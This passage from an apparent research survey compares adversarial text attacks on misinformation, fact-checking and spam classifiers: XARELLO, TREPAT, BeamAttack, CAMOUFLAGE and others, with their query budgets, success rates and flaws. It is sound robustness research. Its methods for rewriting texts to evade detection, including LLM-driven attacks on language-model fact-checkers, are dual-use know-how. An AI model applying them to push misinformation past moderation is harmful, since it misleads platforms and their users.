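### Training the choice of replacements once

GBDA fits a new word distribution for every original text. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had already used the Gumbel approximation to train an attack that carries over to new texts. In their Gumbel Attack, one small network picks the words to change and another picks replacements from the 500 most frequent words. After training, the attack changes a text without querying the victim.

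They compared it with a greedy search over the same 500 words. To change two words in an average IMDB review of 326 words, the search needs about 326 queries to rank the words and 1,000 to test the replacements. The trained attack took the least time per text of the methods they tested, even when its training time was divided among the test texts. But the test sets contained up to 60,000 texts, and the training time per text would be higher with fewer.

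With two changed words per review, the greedy search lowered the accuracy of an IMDB classifier by 75%, compared with 25% for the trained attack. Training made the attack fast, but without any feedback on the text it was changing, it often picked replacements that didn't work.

### The BODEGA benchmark

More recent attacks combine learning with feedback during the attack. One of them, XARELLO, was developed by researchers who had already built a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, call this benchmark BODEGA. It has four tasks, each with 400 to 416 texts to attack:

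- **Hyperpartisan news:** decide whether a whole article comes from a strongly partisan source.
- **Propaganda:** decide whether a single sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique.
- **Fact checking:** decide whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim.
- **Rumours:** decide whether a Twitter thread, including the replies, started with a rumour.

The attacker sees the victim's confidence scores and can send any number of queries, which the benchmark records. For each text, the BODEGA score is

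$$\text{score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic} \times \text{character}.$$

Confusion is 1 if the victim's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score is a model's estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning. The character score is 1 minus the share of characters that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If an attack changes the label with a semantic score of 0.75 and a character score of 0.9, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The final result averages the scores over all texts, with failures counting as zero.

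In the untargeted version of the benchmark, confusion includes texts that the victim had labelled wrongly before the attack, so it isn't quite the same as the attack success rate. The targeted version uses only non-credible texts that the victim had correctly detected.

Przybyła and colleagues tested eight existing attacks on four victim classifiers: an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google. The table shows the average BODEGA score and number of queries in the untargeted version. DeepWordBug misspells important words, and BAE is a version of BAE-R that can also insert words.

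| Attack | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 / 910 | 0.46 / 76 | 0.57 / 153 | 0.25 / 860 |
| Genetic | 0.38 / 1,741 | 0.49 / 887 | 0.52 / 846 | 0.24 / 2,605 |
| PWWS | 0.37 / 2,052 | 0.46 / 132 | 0.48 / 226 | 0.21 / 1,107 |
| TextFooler | 0.34 / 793 | 0.41 / 62 | 0.46 / 110 | 0.18 / 654 |
| PSO | 0.19 / 309 | 0.41 / 100 | 0.44 / 145 | 0.12 / 330 |
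| BAE | 0.36 / 589 | 0.14 / 33 | 0.35 / 79 | 0.10 / 311 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 / 391 | 0.20 / 27 | 0.26 / 54 | 0.13 / 236 |
| SCPN | 0.00 / 12 | 0.11 / 12 | 0.07 / 12 | 0.01 / 11 |

BERT-ATTACK had the highest score on three of the four tasks. The attacks ran with their default settings, which have different constraints, so the table doesn't show which search algorithm is best.

SCPN is the only attack in the table that freely rewrites whole sentences, and it has learned nothing about the victim. Its scores are low mainly because its texts had little to do with the originals, with an average semantic score of only 0.09 on the news articles. Przybyła and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the small number of candidates it can try, but on the same articles SCPN changed the label 82% of the time with 12 queries, while TextFooler changed it 77% of the time with 793.

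The character score would also penalise a much better paraphraser. "You could not fault the actor's performance" is a good paraphrase of "Perfect performance by the actor", but most of the characters differ. BODEGA therefore favours attacks that replace a few words, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the rewrite is bad.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is still correct either. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts that BERT-ATTACK produced against the LSTM in each task. In 14 of these 80 texts, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. One changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film", which the evidence contradicts.

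Later papers also use the benchmark. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a shared task that added a fifth dataset. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses BODEGA to test TREPAT, which rephrases texts with a ready-made language model.

### How XARELLO learns from its attempts

XARELLO, the attack in *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), is designed to imitate a persistent attacker who learns about a victim over time. It first practises on one victim classifier, then uses what it has learned to attack new texts. Like a word-search attack, it replaces one token at a time. BERT proposes 20 substitutes for each position, so a text of 512 tokens has 10,240 possible replacements.

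XARELLO chooses among them with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A neural network estimates a value Q(s, a) for making replacement a in the current text s. The reward r is 1 if the replacement changes the victim's label. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the victim's confidence in its original label falls. Training moves the network's estimate towards

$$r + 0.5\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

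where s′ is the text after the replacement and a′ is a possible next one. Suppose a replacement lowers the victim's confidence from 90% to 70%, and the network expects the best next replacement to change the label. The first replacement is then worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. A greedy search would give it only 0.2, so XARELLO can learn to make replacements that prepare the way for others.

The network estimates the values of all possible replacements in one pass, without querying the victim. XARELLO can therefore skip the ranking queries and start with the most promising replacement.

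This ability requires a long adaptation phase. XARELLO trains on 1,670 rumour threads, 2,920 propaganda sentences or 3,200 texts for each of the other two tasks, and makes 20 passes through them. On each pass, it attacks every text five times, with up to five replacements per attempt. At first it picks all its replacements at random, but the random share falls to 10% over the first 30% of the phase.

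With one query per replacement, training on 3,200 texts requires between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries, not counting the tests on another 400 texts after each pass. Training took between 18 and 42 hours on one graphics processor. An attacker has to repeat it for every victim classifier and task, so it is worthwhile only with enough texts to attack.

During the attack, XARELLO no longer learns. For short texts, it makes ten attempts with up to 5 replacements each, then five with up to 10, two with up to 25 and one with up to 50, for a total of at most 200 replacements. The limits are five times as high for news articles and rumour threads.

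### What XARELLO gains from learning

Przybyła and colleagues also ran XARELLO without the adaptation phase. This version has the same substitutes and number of attempts, so any difference between the two comes from learning. The table shows how often each attack changed the victim's label and how many queries it used per text, excluding queries used for adaptation. The Gemma model has 2 billion parameters.

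| Task | Victim | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, not adapted | XARELLO, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | LSTM | 80.0% / 61 | 92.8% / 61 | 99.0% / 15 |
| Propaganda | BERT | 69.7% / 80 | 76.9% / 90 | 96.2% / 30 |
| Propaganda | Gemma | 72.4% / 78 | 89.9% / 60 | 98.6% / 15 |
| Fact checking | LSTM | 85.7% / 133 | 93.8% / 56 | 100% / 5 |
| Fact checking | BERT | 77.0% / 147 | 86.2% / 74 | 99.5% / 7 |
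| Fact checking | Gemma | 83.2% / 192 | 90.4% / 66 | 99.5% / 7 |
| Rumours | LSTM | 79.0% / 986 | 53.7% / 618 | 97.3% / 84 |
| Rumours | BERT | 43.9% / 774 | 33.3% / 764 | 43.6% / 632 |
| Rumours | Gemma | 72.5% / 703 | 43.4% / 666 | 49.2% / 539 |
| News | LSTM | 98.0% / 488 | 76.0% / 446 | 84.8% / 256 |
| News | BERT | 96.5% / 648 | 56.0% / 600 | 58.3% / 564 |
| News | Gemma | 90.5% / 943 | 75.2% / 428 | 75.7% / 374 |

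Learning made a large difference on the two tasks with shorter texts. For fact checking, the adapted version of XARELLO fooled BERT on almost every text with about 7 queries, a tenth as many as without adaptation and a twentieth as many as BERT-ATTACK. XARELLO can't insert, delete or reorder words, so an attack can succeed with very few queries per text without free rewriting, as long as it has been trained against the victim classifier. Learning therefore likely also accounts for much of the efficiency of the trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues.

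Even without adaptation, XARELLO changed the label more often than BERT-ATTACK on both of these tasks. However, its propaganda texts were less similar to the originals in meaning and characters. Against BERT, its BODEGA score on the propaganda task was 0.36, compared with 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK and 0.51 for the adapted version.

On news articles, learning hardly helped XARELLO against BERT and Gemma, and BERT-ATTACK succeeded far more often. An article usually needs more than five replacements, but XARELLO can make only five per attempt during adaptation, so it rarely has a successful attempt to learn from. Przybyła and colleagues suggest allowing longer attempts in this phase, which would use even more queries.

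Rumour threads are also long, but the result depended on the victim and the type of attack. When XARELLO only had to disguise rumours that the victim had detected, it fooled Gemma every time with an average of 46 queries, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded 93.3% of the time with an average of 259. Hiding a rumour seems easier than making an ordinary thread look like one.

XARELLO's texts are less impressive than its success rates. The researchers examined 67 propaganda sentences that fooled BERT after XARELLO changed them. Many contained invented words, because XARELLO often replaces only part of a word. For example, "spread and worsen" became "slow and badn". Some of the invented words are easy to overlook, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically".

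Other replacements toned the sentence down. "That type of injustice" became "that type of work", and "vicious comments" became "comments". Emotional language is often what makes a sentence propaganda, so the classifier may be right to change its label in such cases. XARELLO's reward has no term for meaning or grammar, and the agent seems to have learned that removing the offending word is an easy way to succeed.

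### A smaller amount of training

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only to choose substitutes, and the rest of the attack is an ordinary search. The method starts with BERT, which can already suggest words for a gap in a text, and trains about 0.6 million of its 110 million parameters. During training, the model replaces tokens at random positions and gets a reward equal to the fall in the victim's confidence. On a new text, the attack ranks tokens by importance, which it measures by deleting them, and tries up to 40 substitutes for each of the top three.

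The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers on sentence pairs after the attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets. The attacks could change only the second sentence in each pair. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with different kinds.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, same kinds | MNLI, different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.0% (60) | 9.6% (78) | 8.3% (86) |
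| BERT-ATTACK | 5.7% (16) | 7.9% (19) | 7.0% (24) |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.7% (18) | 3.0% (14) | 2.1% (32) |
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.0% (13) | 0.9% (15) | 0.8% (16) |

Training reduced the remaining accuracy by more than half on all three test sets, although the untrained version was already very effective. Training saved few queries on two of the three sets. The sentences are so short that ranking their tokens accounts for much of the query total, and this attack still has to rank them for every text. XARELLO saves more queries because its network also learns where to make the changes.

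The comparison with TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK is less reliable. Their MNLI figures are identical to those that Guo and colleagues published in 2021, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them. Both versions of RL-ATTACK were also less constrained, because their output didn't have to be grammatical or even use real words. In one example, the attack replaced the full stop after "those people" with a "g", so the sentence ended in "those peopleg", and the classifier no longer classified it as following from the first sentence.

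## Rephrasing by a ready-made language model within 50 queries

XARELLO and the trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues need few queries per text because they have been trained against the victim classifier, but that training can take hundreds of thousands of queries. An attacker who can send only a few dozen texts needs another way to get good candidates. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024, revised 2025) introduced TREPAT, an attack by XARELLO's developers that uses ready-made language models, which can rephrase a sentence in many ways without any information about the victim.

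Przybyła and colleagues allowed every attack 50 queries per text. Social media platforms don't disclose how many posts a user may submit in a short time, but companies that offer posting tools cite limits of 10 to 100 a day. These limits are only a rough guide to how many queries an attacker could make, since an attacker could use several accounts. A single account limited to 50 posts a day would need a whole day to attack one text. TREPAT also uses the victim's confidence scores, which a platform that simply removes a post doesn't reveal.

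### From a rephrased sentence to small edits

TREPAT first cuts the text into fragments, because small language models often leave out parts of a long sentence when they rephrase it. It splits at line breaks and between sentences, then at punctuation such as commas and colons if the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters. The language model then writes five rephrasings of each fragment.

In one of the paper's examples, a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." A single new word might have been enough to change the victim's label, so TREPAT splits the rephrasing into separate edits instead of just sending it to the victim whole.

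To do so, it uses the Wagner-Fischer algorithm, which finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of words into another. Here the number is six. TREPAT then merges neighbouring operations, which leaves three edits:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The first two would be difficult for an attack like BERT-ATTACK, which replaces one word at a time. "Rise in food prices" is fine, but "surge of food prices" is a little awkward, and "is caused in widespread discontent" makes no sense.

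TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete words, which often result from the language model moving a phrase. If a rephrasing moves "in March" from the end of a sentence to the beginning, the algorithm finds one deletion and one insertion, and applying only the deletion would remove the date. TREPAT also discards edits that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text.

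A beam search then combines the remaining edits. It applies them one at a time, sends each new version to the victim and keeps the five versions that lower the victim's confidence the most. Two edits can't change the same words. The search stops as soon as the label changes. If it runs out of edits first, the language model rephrases the best version so far and the process starts again.

The three edits to the food-prices sentence can form only seven versions, so the search could test them all. But an article with 15 fragments, five rephrasings of each and three edits per rephrasing could have 225 edits, too many to test each one with 50 queries.

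### Why ranking fails on long texts

Przybyła and colleagues compared TREPAT with BeamAttack and with BERT-ATTACK, the strongest attack in their original BODEGA experiments. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) introduced BeamAttack for a shared task, where it got the second-best BODEGA score. BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack both begin by ranking the words.

BERT-ATTACK (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one query per word to rank the words in a text. For a 700-word article, that is 14 times the 50-query budget before the attack tests a single replacement. BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack therefore fooled none of the victim classifiers on any of the 400 news articles.

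The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's label. The average text lengths come from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The TREPAT figures are for the split version in the 2024 paper.

| Texts | Average length | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | BERT-ATTACK without ranking, 50 queries | BeamAttack, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries |
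|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 22 words | 69.7% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 24.0% | 41.3% |
| Fact checking | 47 words | 77.0% | 30.9% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 39.8% |
| Rumours | 146 words | 43.9% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 15.7% |
| News | 314 words | 96.5% | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 25.8% |

News articles were the easiest texts for BERT-ATTACK to attack without a query limit, but they became impossible with a limit of 50. Its success on propaganda sentences only halved. BERT-ATTACK uses one query per word to rank the words in a text, so a 22-word sentence leaves 28 queries for replacements, while a 47-word text leaves only three. The few successes on rumours probably came from unusually short threads.

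Ranking also takes up a larger share of the queries on long texts when there is no query limit. In the original tests by Li and colleagues, BERT-ATTACK used an average of 213 queries on 43-word news items, about a fifth of them for ranking. On 885-word articles, it used 1,558 queries, more than half of them for ranking.

To avoid using queries to rank the words, Przybyła and colleagues built a version of BERT-ATTACK that goes through them in random order, so it can test a replacement with its first query. Jin and colleagues had found that TextFooler became ineffective when it picked words at random, but they gave it no tight query limit. Under the 50-query limit, the effect of ranking depended on the texts. On propaganda sentences, the two versions did equally well. On fact checking, ranking nearly doubled the success rate, perhaps because only a few words determine whether the evidence supports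 a claim. On news articles, only the random version had any success.

TREPAT doesn't rank words either, so part of its advantage on long texts comes from using every query to test a change. Word replacement can also work on long texts within 50 queries. Against the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, random BERT-ATTACK changed the label on 27.8% of news articles, compared with 22.5% for the better version of the revised TREPAT.

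### Whole rephrasings and split ones

The revised paper adds a simpler version of TREPAT that skips the splitting and replaces a fragment with its whole rephrasing. This version had by far the highest success rates against BERT. It changed the label on 56.3% of the propaganda sentences, 64.4% of the fact-checking texts and 30% of the news articles, compared with 34.6%, 30.9% and 0% for BERT-ATTACK.

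However, the rephrasings often strayed from the original. The next table shows the results against the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, again with 50 queries. Each cell gives the share of labels changed, the semantic score and the character score.

| Texts | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK without ranking | Whole rephrasings | Split rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 36.3% / 0.74 / 0.93 | 36.3% / 0.73 / 0.92 | 74.8% / 0.41 / 0.36 | 39.2% / 0.72 / 0.82 |
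| Fact checking | 33.1% / 0.76 / 0.97 | 20.5% / 0.74 / 0.97 | 54.8% / 0.69 / 0.76 | 34.1% / 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Rumours | 7.2% / 0.52 / 0.97 | 11.3% / 0.46 / 0.98 | 21.9% / 0.71 / 0.75 | 18.3% / 0.86 / 0.94 |
| News | 0% | 20.0% / 0.68 / 1.00 | 23.3% / 0.92 / 0.98 | 12.8% / 0.94 / 1.00 |

On propaganda sentences, rephrasing the whole sentence changed the label about twice as often as BERT-ATTACK did, but the semantic score was only 0.41. This and a character score of 0.36 reduced the overall BODEGA score to 0.16, compared with 0.25 for BERT-ATTACK. Many of the successful rephrasings probably changed the meaning.

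Splitting restored most of the similarity but removed most of the advantage in success. On propaganda, the split version fooled Gemma on only 12 more sentences than BERT-ATTACK did, out of 416. On fact checking, the difference was four texts out of 405. Either difference could easily be due to chance, so BERT-ATTACK and the split version of TREPAT are about equally good on short texts, at least against Gemma. Against the LSTM, the split version did much better on fact checking, at 57.5% compared with 33.3%.

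The case for rephrasing is stronger on longer texts. On rumour threads, the split version changed Gemma's label more than twice as often as BERT-ATTACK did and preserved more of the meaning. On news articles, whole rephrasings did better than split ones, probably because a large change affects the victim more than a small one and 50 queries are too few to combine many small changes.

Whole rephrasings also look much more faithful on news articles, with a semantic score of 0.92, partly because the rest of the article stays the same. The rephrased sentence may be just as far from its original as in the propaganda task, but it counts for less in a long text. This scoring is reasonable for an article whose message doesn't depend on one sentence, but it would miss a serious error in a single important fact.

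The random version of BERT-ATTACK changed less than half a percent of the characters in the news articles, yet its semantic score was only 0.68. A few replaced words are unlikely to distort an article that much, so the score may reflect something else, such as changes in formatting. It is therefore not good evidence that TREPAT preserves the meaning of articles better.

### A small language model is nearly enough

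TREPAT doesn't need a large generator. In the 2024 paper, Przybyła and colleagues tried six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on development texts. These are the BODEGA scores, averaged over the victims:

| Generator | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
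| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The three largest models did best overall, but the smallest scored almost as well. Averaged over the four tasks, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.214 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.226. The smaller Gemma was the only clearly weak generator. The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiments because its developers had released more information about how they built it.

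The type of instruction made little difference either. On propaganda, for example, the scores ranged only from 0.22 to 0.24 across six types of instruction. Asking for a less formal style worked best on the two tasks with short texts, and asking for a more formal style did on the two with long texts.

All of these generators are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A better model might write more faithful rephrasings, which would help the version that uses them whole. But the researchers noticed that the language models often replaced toxic or crude wording with euphemisms that didn't suit the texts, and a better model might do the same. In the propaganda task, this could also inflate the success rate, as XARELLO's toned-down sentences may have done.

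### BeamAttack with more queries

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BeamAttack. Przybyła and colleagues adapted BERT-ATTACK to the 50-query limit by removing its ranking, but for BeamAttack they only chose the smallest settings its developers had considered. They acknowledge that BeamAttack still attempted too many queries, and they expect it and other methods to do better with proper tuning.

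The reason is BeamAttack's search method. After ranking the words, it tries substitutes from a language model for the most important one, and it can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. It keeps the k best versions and tries b substitutes for the next word in each, so every step after the first takes up to k × b queries. In this comparison, k and b are both 10, so a step can take 100 queries, twice the entire budget. A 22-word sentence needs 22 queries for ranking and about 10 for the first word, which leaves only 18 for the second.

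BeamAttack also keeps searching after its first success until it has several adversarial examples, five in this comparison, and returns the one closest in meaning to the original. This is useful when queries are plentiful, but with a budget of 50 the attack can run out of queries before it finds more than one example.

Przybyła and colleagues also tested limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries, and BeamAttack did better with the higher limits. The improvement probably appears first on short texts. In small-scale tests by Fazla and colleagues, BeamAttack fooled a RoBERTa classifier on every fact-checking text, using an average of 112 queries. It needed 733 queries against BERT on the same task, and 5,947 on rumour threads, so even 250 queries would often be too few.

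With no limit, Fazla and colleagues used larger settings and got much higher success rates than any attack achieved with 50 queries. These are their results against BERT:

| Texts | Success | Queries | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 98% | 1,373 | 12.6 |
| Fact checking | 100% | 1,391 | 8.0 |
| Rumours | 80% | 10,619 | 70.3 |
| News | 100% | 4,328 | 86.0 |

Their abstract reports a success rate of over 99%, but the rate was about 97% across all tasks and victim classifiers, and well below 99% on rumours.

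Attacks use many of the extra queries to look for a better text when they can already succeed. On 30 propaganda sentences, BeamAttack fooled a RoBERTa classifier 93% of the time with 531 queries. Increasing both k and b from 10 to 100 raised the success rate to 100% and the BODEGA score from 0.44 to 0.55, but took 16,500 queries.

In the shared task's human evaluation, however, only 7% of BeamAttack's texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One text said that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants" instead of "stopped being together". All the texts came from the fact-checking task, and 96% targeted a RoBERTa classifier that its developers had trained to resist attacks, so the sample was probably harder than average. But BeamAttack's automatic semantic score on this task and classifier was 0.84, higher than most of TREPAT's scores. An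 automatic score is therefore weak evidence that any of these attacks preserves meaning.

### Meaning and naturalness

Przybyła and colleagues asked linguists to compare the texts of TREPAT and BERT-ATTACK and judge separately which preserved the meaning better and which sounded more authentic. They explained in the instructions that one question would not be enough, because replacing "destroy" with "save" can sound more natural than replacing it with "knock" but reverses the meaning.

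In the paper's examples, TREPAT usually kept the meaning better, but its rewrites didn't always sound more natural. In one propaganda sentence, TREPAT changed "they know nothing at all about catholicism" to "they don't have a clue about catholicism", which is less formal but acceptable. BERT-ATTACK only changed "know" to "knows", which preserves the meaning but is ungrammatical.

The difference was larger in fact checking, where one wrong number can make a claim false. BERT-ATTACK changed the claim that a film is "8 years old" to "1 years old", while TREPAT left the claim unchanged and reworded the evidence. BERT-ATTACK also changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987. TREPAT kept the year but wrote "an american 1986 american movie". In a text about a mythical horse with eight legs, BERT-ATTACK changed the number to six, and TREPAT replaced "legs" with "hooves!".

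TREPAT also made mistakes that could change the label. In one example, the claim is that Colin Kaepernick plays for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence is that this team selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT replaced the team's name in the evidence by repeating the words about the draft. Przybyła and colleagues describe this as repeating the same information, but the evidence no longer mentions the team, so it may no longer support the claim. Splitting a rephrasing into separate edits can cause such errors because the edits belonged together in the rephrased sentence.

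### The work that the query count leaves out

TREPAT's queries are only part of its cost, because a language model also has to write the rephrasings. Przybyła and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that the computation grows with the number of tokens a model processes and with its number of parameters. For a text of L tokens, a generator with 7 billion parameters writes five rephrasings, or about 5L tokens. A BERT classifier with 0.11 billion parameters reads 50L tokens if the attack uses its full budget. The ratio of the generator's work to the victim's is then

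$$\frac{5L \times 7}{50L \times 0.11} \approx 6.4.$$

Generating the rephrasings therefore takes about six times as much computation as answering all 50 queries. This estimate leaves out the instructions the generator has to process, and any further rounds of rephrasing would add to it. The difference in time could be even greater, because a language model generates one token at a time, while BERT processes a whole text at once.

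BERT-ATTACK needs very little computation to generate substitutes, because BERT reads the original once and suggests them for every word. Li and colleagues don't mask the words, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". When the victim is a small classifier on the attacker's own machine, BERT-ATTACK could therefore use several hundred queries and still need less computation than TREPAT.

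A smaller generator would close most of this gap. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratio falls from 6.4 to about 0.9, while the BODEGA score is only about 4% lower than with OLMo. An attacker who tests several victims can also reuse the first set of rephrasings, since the language model writes them before it receives any feedback from a victim.

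## Language models and people who rewrite from the classifier's answers

TREPAT first collects several rephrasings, then uses up to 50 queries to find a combination that works. An attacker can also write one version at a time, using the classifier's answer to write the next. A person or a language model can change a whole sentence at once this way, so researchers who test such attacks often allow only eight or ten attempts per text.

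### Ten attempts with yes-or-no answers

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that check short factual claims. These systems search for evidence, compare it with the claim and label the claim true or false. A rewritten claim can fool them by leading the search to the wrong evidence or by confusing the comparison. The attacker sees only the final label, so they can't tell which step went wrong.

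In CAMOUFLAGE, GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a program tests the rewrite with two measures of similarity and two language model checks, one for meaning and one for readability. If the rewrite fails a test or doesn't change the victim's label, GPT-4o uses the results of all the attempts so far to revise the instructions for the next one. The attack stops at the first success or after ten queries. The published algorithm sends every rewrite to the victim, even if it has already failed a test of meaning, so some of the ten queries can't produce a success.

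The researchers tested the attack against four systems, using 500 political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. ICL and Verifact are research systems that combine Google searches with a language model. ClaimBuster is one of the earliest automated fact-checkers, and Perplexity is a commercial search service. The table shows the success rates on claims that each system originally labelled correctly. CLARE is a word-level attack that replaces, inserts and merges words.

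| Attack | ICL | Verifact | ClaimBuster | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.1% | 2.2% | 23.9% | 1.2% |
| CLARE | 3.9% | 1.5% | 26.6% | 0.5% |
| CAMOUFLAGE, fixed instructions | 20.1% | 35.9% | 95.0% | 14.6% |
| CAMOUFLAGE, reads the last attempt | 25.0% | 39.6% | 93.1% | 18.1% |
| CAMOUFLAGE, reads all attempts | 30.4% | 40.3% | 97.0% | 20.0% |

The full version succeeded 46.92% of the time on average, but only 30.2% excluding ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster often returned a result of not enough information for a rewritten claim. The researchers counted this as a wrong label, although it is easier to cause than a false claim being labeled true.

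The comparison with word-level attacks is also weaker than it looks. TextFooler and CLARE need confidence scores, which the attackers did not have. Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues therefore ran them on a stand-in, a RoBERTa classifier that judges claims without evidence, and tried the resulting texts on the real systems. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair. A label-only word attack would have been a better comparison, since such attacks often fooled BERT within 50 queries in Guo and colleagues' tests.

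### How much the answers contribute

With fixed instructions, GPT-4o keeps rewriting the claim, and the victim's answers only determine when it stops. This version succeeded on an average of 23.5% of claims across the three newer systems, more than three quarters of the full version's 30.2%. Most of the success therefore comes from having ten chances to rewrite the whole claim.

Reading the earlier attempts helped most against ICL, where it raised the success rate by ten percentage points. Against Verifact, the gain was about 18 claims out of 412, which could easily be due to chance.

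The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "reportedly", which can change the correct label. If the false claim "the law raised taxes" becomes "the law reportedly raised taxes", it may well be true. Three annotators judged 200 pairs of claims to help set the similarity thresholds, but they didn't check the final successful rewrites.

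The researchers also tried a defence in which a language model simplifies each claim before it goes to the fact-checker. This reduced the attack's success rate by 40% to 65%, depending on the system.

### What the model calls cost

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with the same two roles and the same limit of ten queries. The two papers share three authors, and every success rate is identical to the second decimal place. The 2026 results therefore almost certainly come from the same experiment and don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

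In the later paper, an attack took 45 to 90 seconds and $0.30 to $0.50 in GPT-4o fees per claim. Four out of five attacks on Perplexity failed, so each success there cost about $1.50 to $2.50.

The number of queries is a very poor guide to this cost. Ten rewritten claims of about 150 characters contain fewer than 400 tokens, while $0.30 would pay for 60,000 input tokens at the prices that Bethany, Choo and colleagues give. The attacker's own model processes nearly all the text, since it has to reread the instructions and the earlier attempts.

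The attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts. Bethany, Choo and colleagues conclude that five attempts would find most of the vulnerable claims at half the cost, and that going beyond ten would add less than two percentage points. The 2025 paper had suggested that more queries could raise the success rate further, but neither paper tested more than ten attempts.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs too many queries

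Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues give two reasons for not training their attacker with reinforcement learning. The first is that several such methods need examples of successful attacks to learn from, which are what the attacker is meant to produce. Other methods can start without them. Roth and colleagues trained their paraphraser from an ordinary paraphrase model, and XARELLO started by choosing replacements at random.

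The second reason is more convincing. If the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, the model can learn only after it happens to succeed. The researchers warn that this could take hundreds of thousands of iterations, each requiring a query to the classifier.

How rarely the model would succeed depends on the victim. If every rewrite had the same probability p of success, the success rate after ten attempts would be

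$$1 - (1-p)^{10}.$$

For the version with fixed instructions, this gives a p of about 1.6% against Perplexity and 26% against ClaimBuster. Some claims are easier than others, so the true average for a first attempt is probably higher. A model in training would get a useful signal from at least one in four rewrites against ClaimBuster, but perhaps only one in 60 against Perplexity.

Even with confidence scores to learn from, training XARELLO or Roth and colleagues' paraphraser can take around 300,000 queries, or more than 16 years at 50 a day. The argument therefore holds for an attacker who has to train on the rate-limited victim itself, whether or not it returns scores.

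This doesn't hold when training queries are easy to make. A company can query its own classifier as often as it likes, and an outside attacker can train on a stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues trained RL-ATTACK offline against inexpensive models, so they don't consider the training queries a serious drawback. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes a generator that learns from a stand-in and sends no queries to the victim. Such an attack works only if the texts also fool the real victim. The poor results of TextFooler and CLARE on the fact-checkers show that it can fail badly when the stand-in works differently from the victim.

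A trained generator also has the advantage of applying what it has learned to every later text. CAMOUFLAGE returns to its initial instructions for each claim, so it loses anything learned about Perplexity from the previous one. Keeping the improved instructions might save queries without any training, but neither paper tests this.

### Explaining the label before rewriting

Sultana and colleagues also relied on labels alone, but attacked general language models that they had instructed to classify texts. In the more elaborate version of their attack, the language model works in four roles. It explains why the victim probably chose its label, turns the explanation into instructions, rewrites the text and scores the similarity to the original. The simpler version leaves out the first two steps. These are the success rates after at most eight rounds of feedback, with the same model as attacker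 and victim:

| Texts | GPT-4o, elaborate | GPT-4o, simple | Llama-3-70B, elaborate | Llama-3-70B, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
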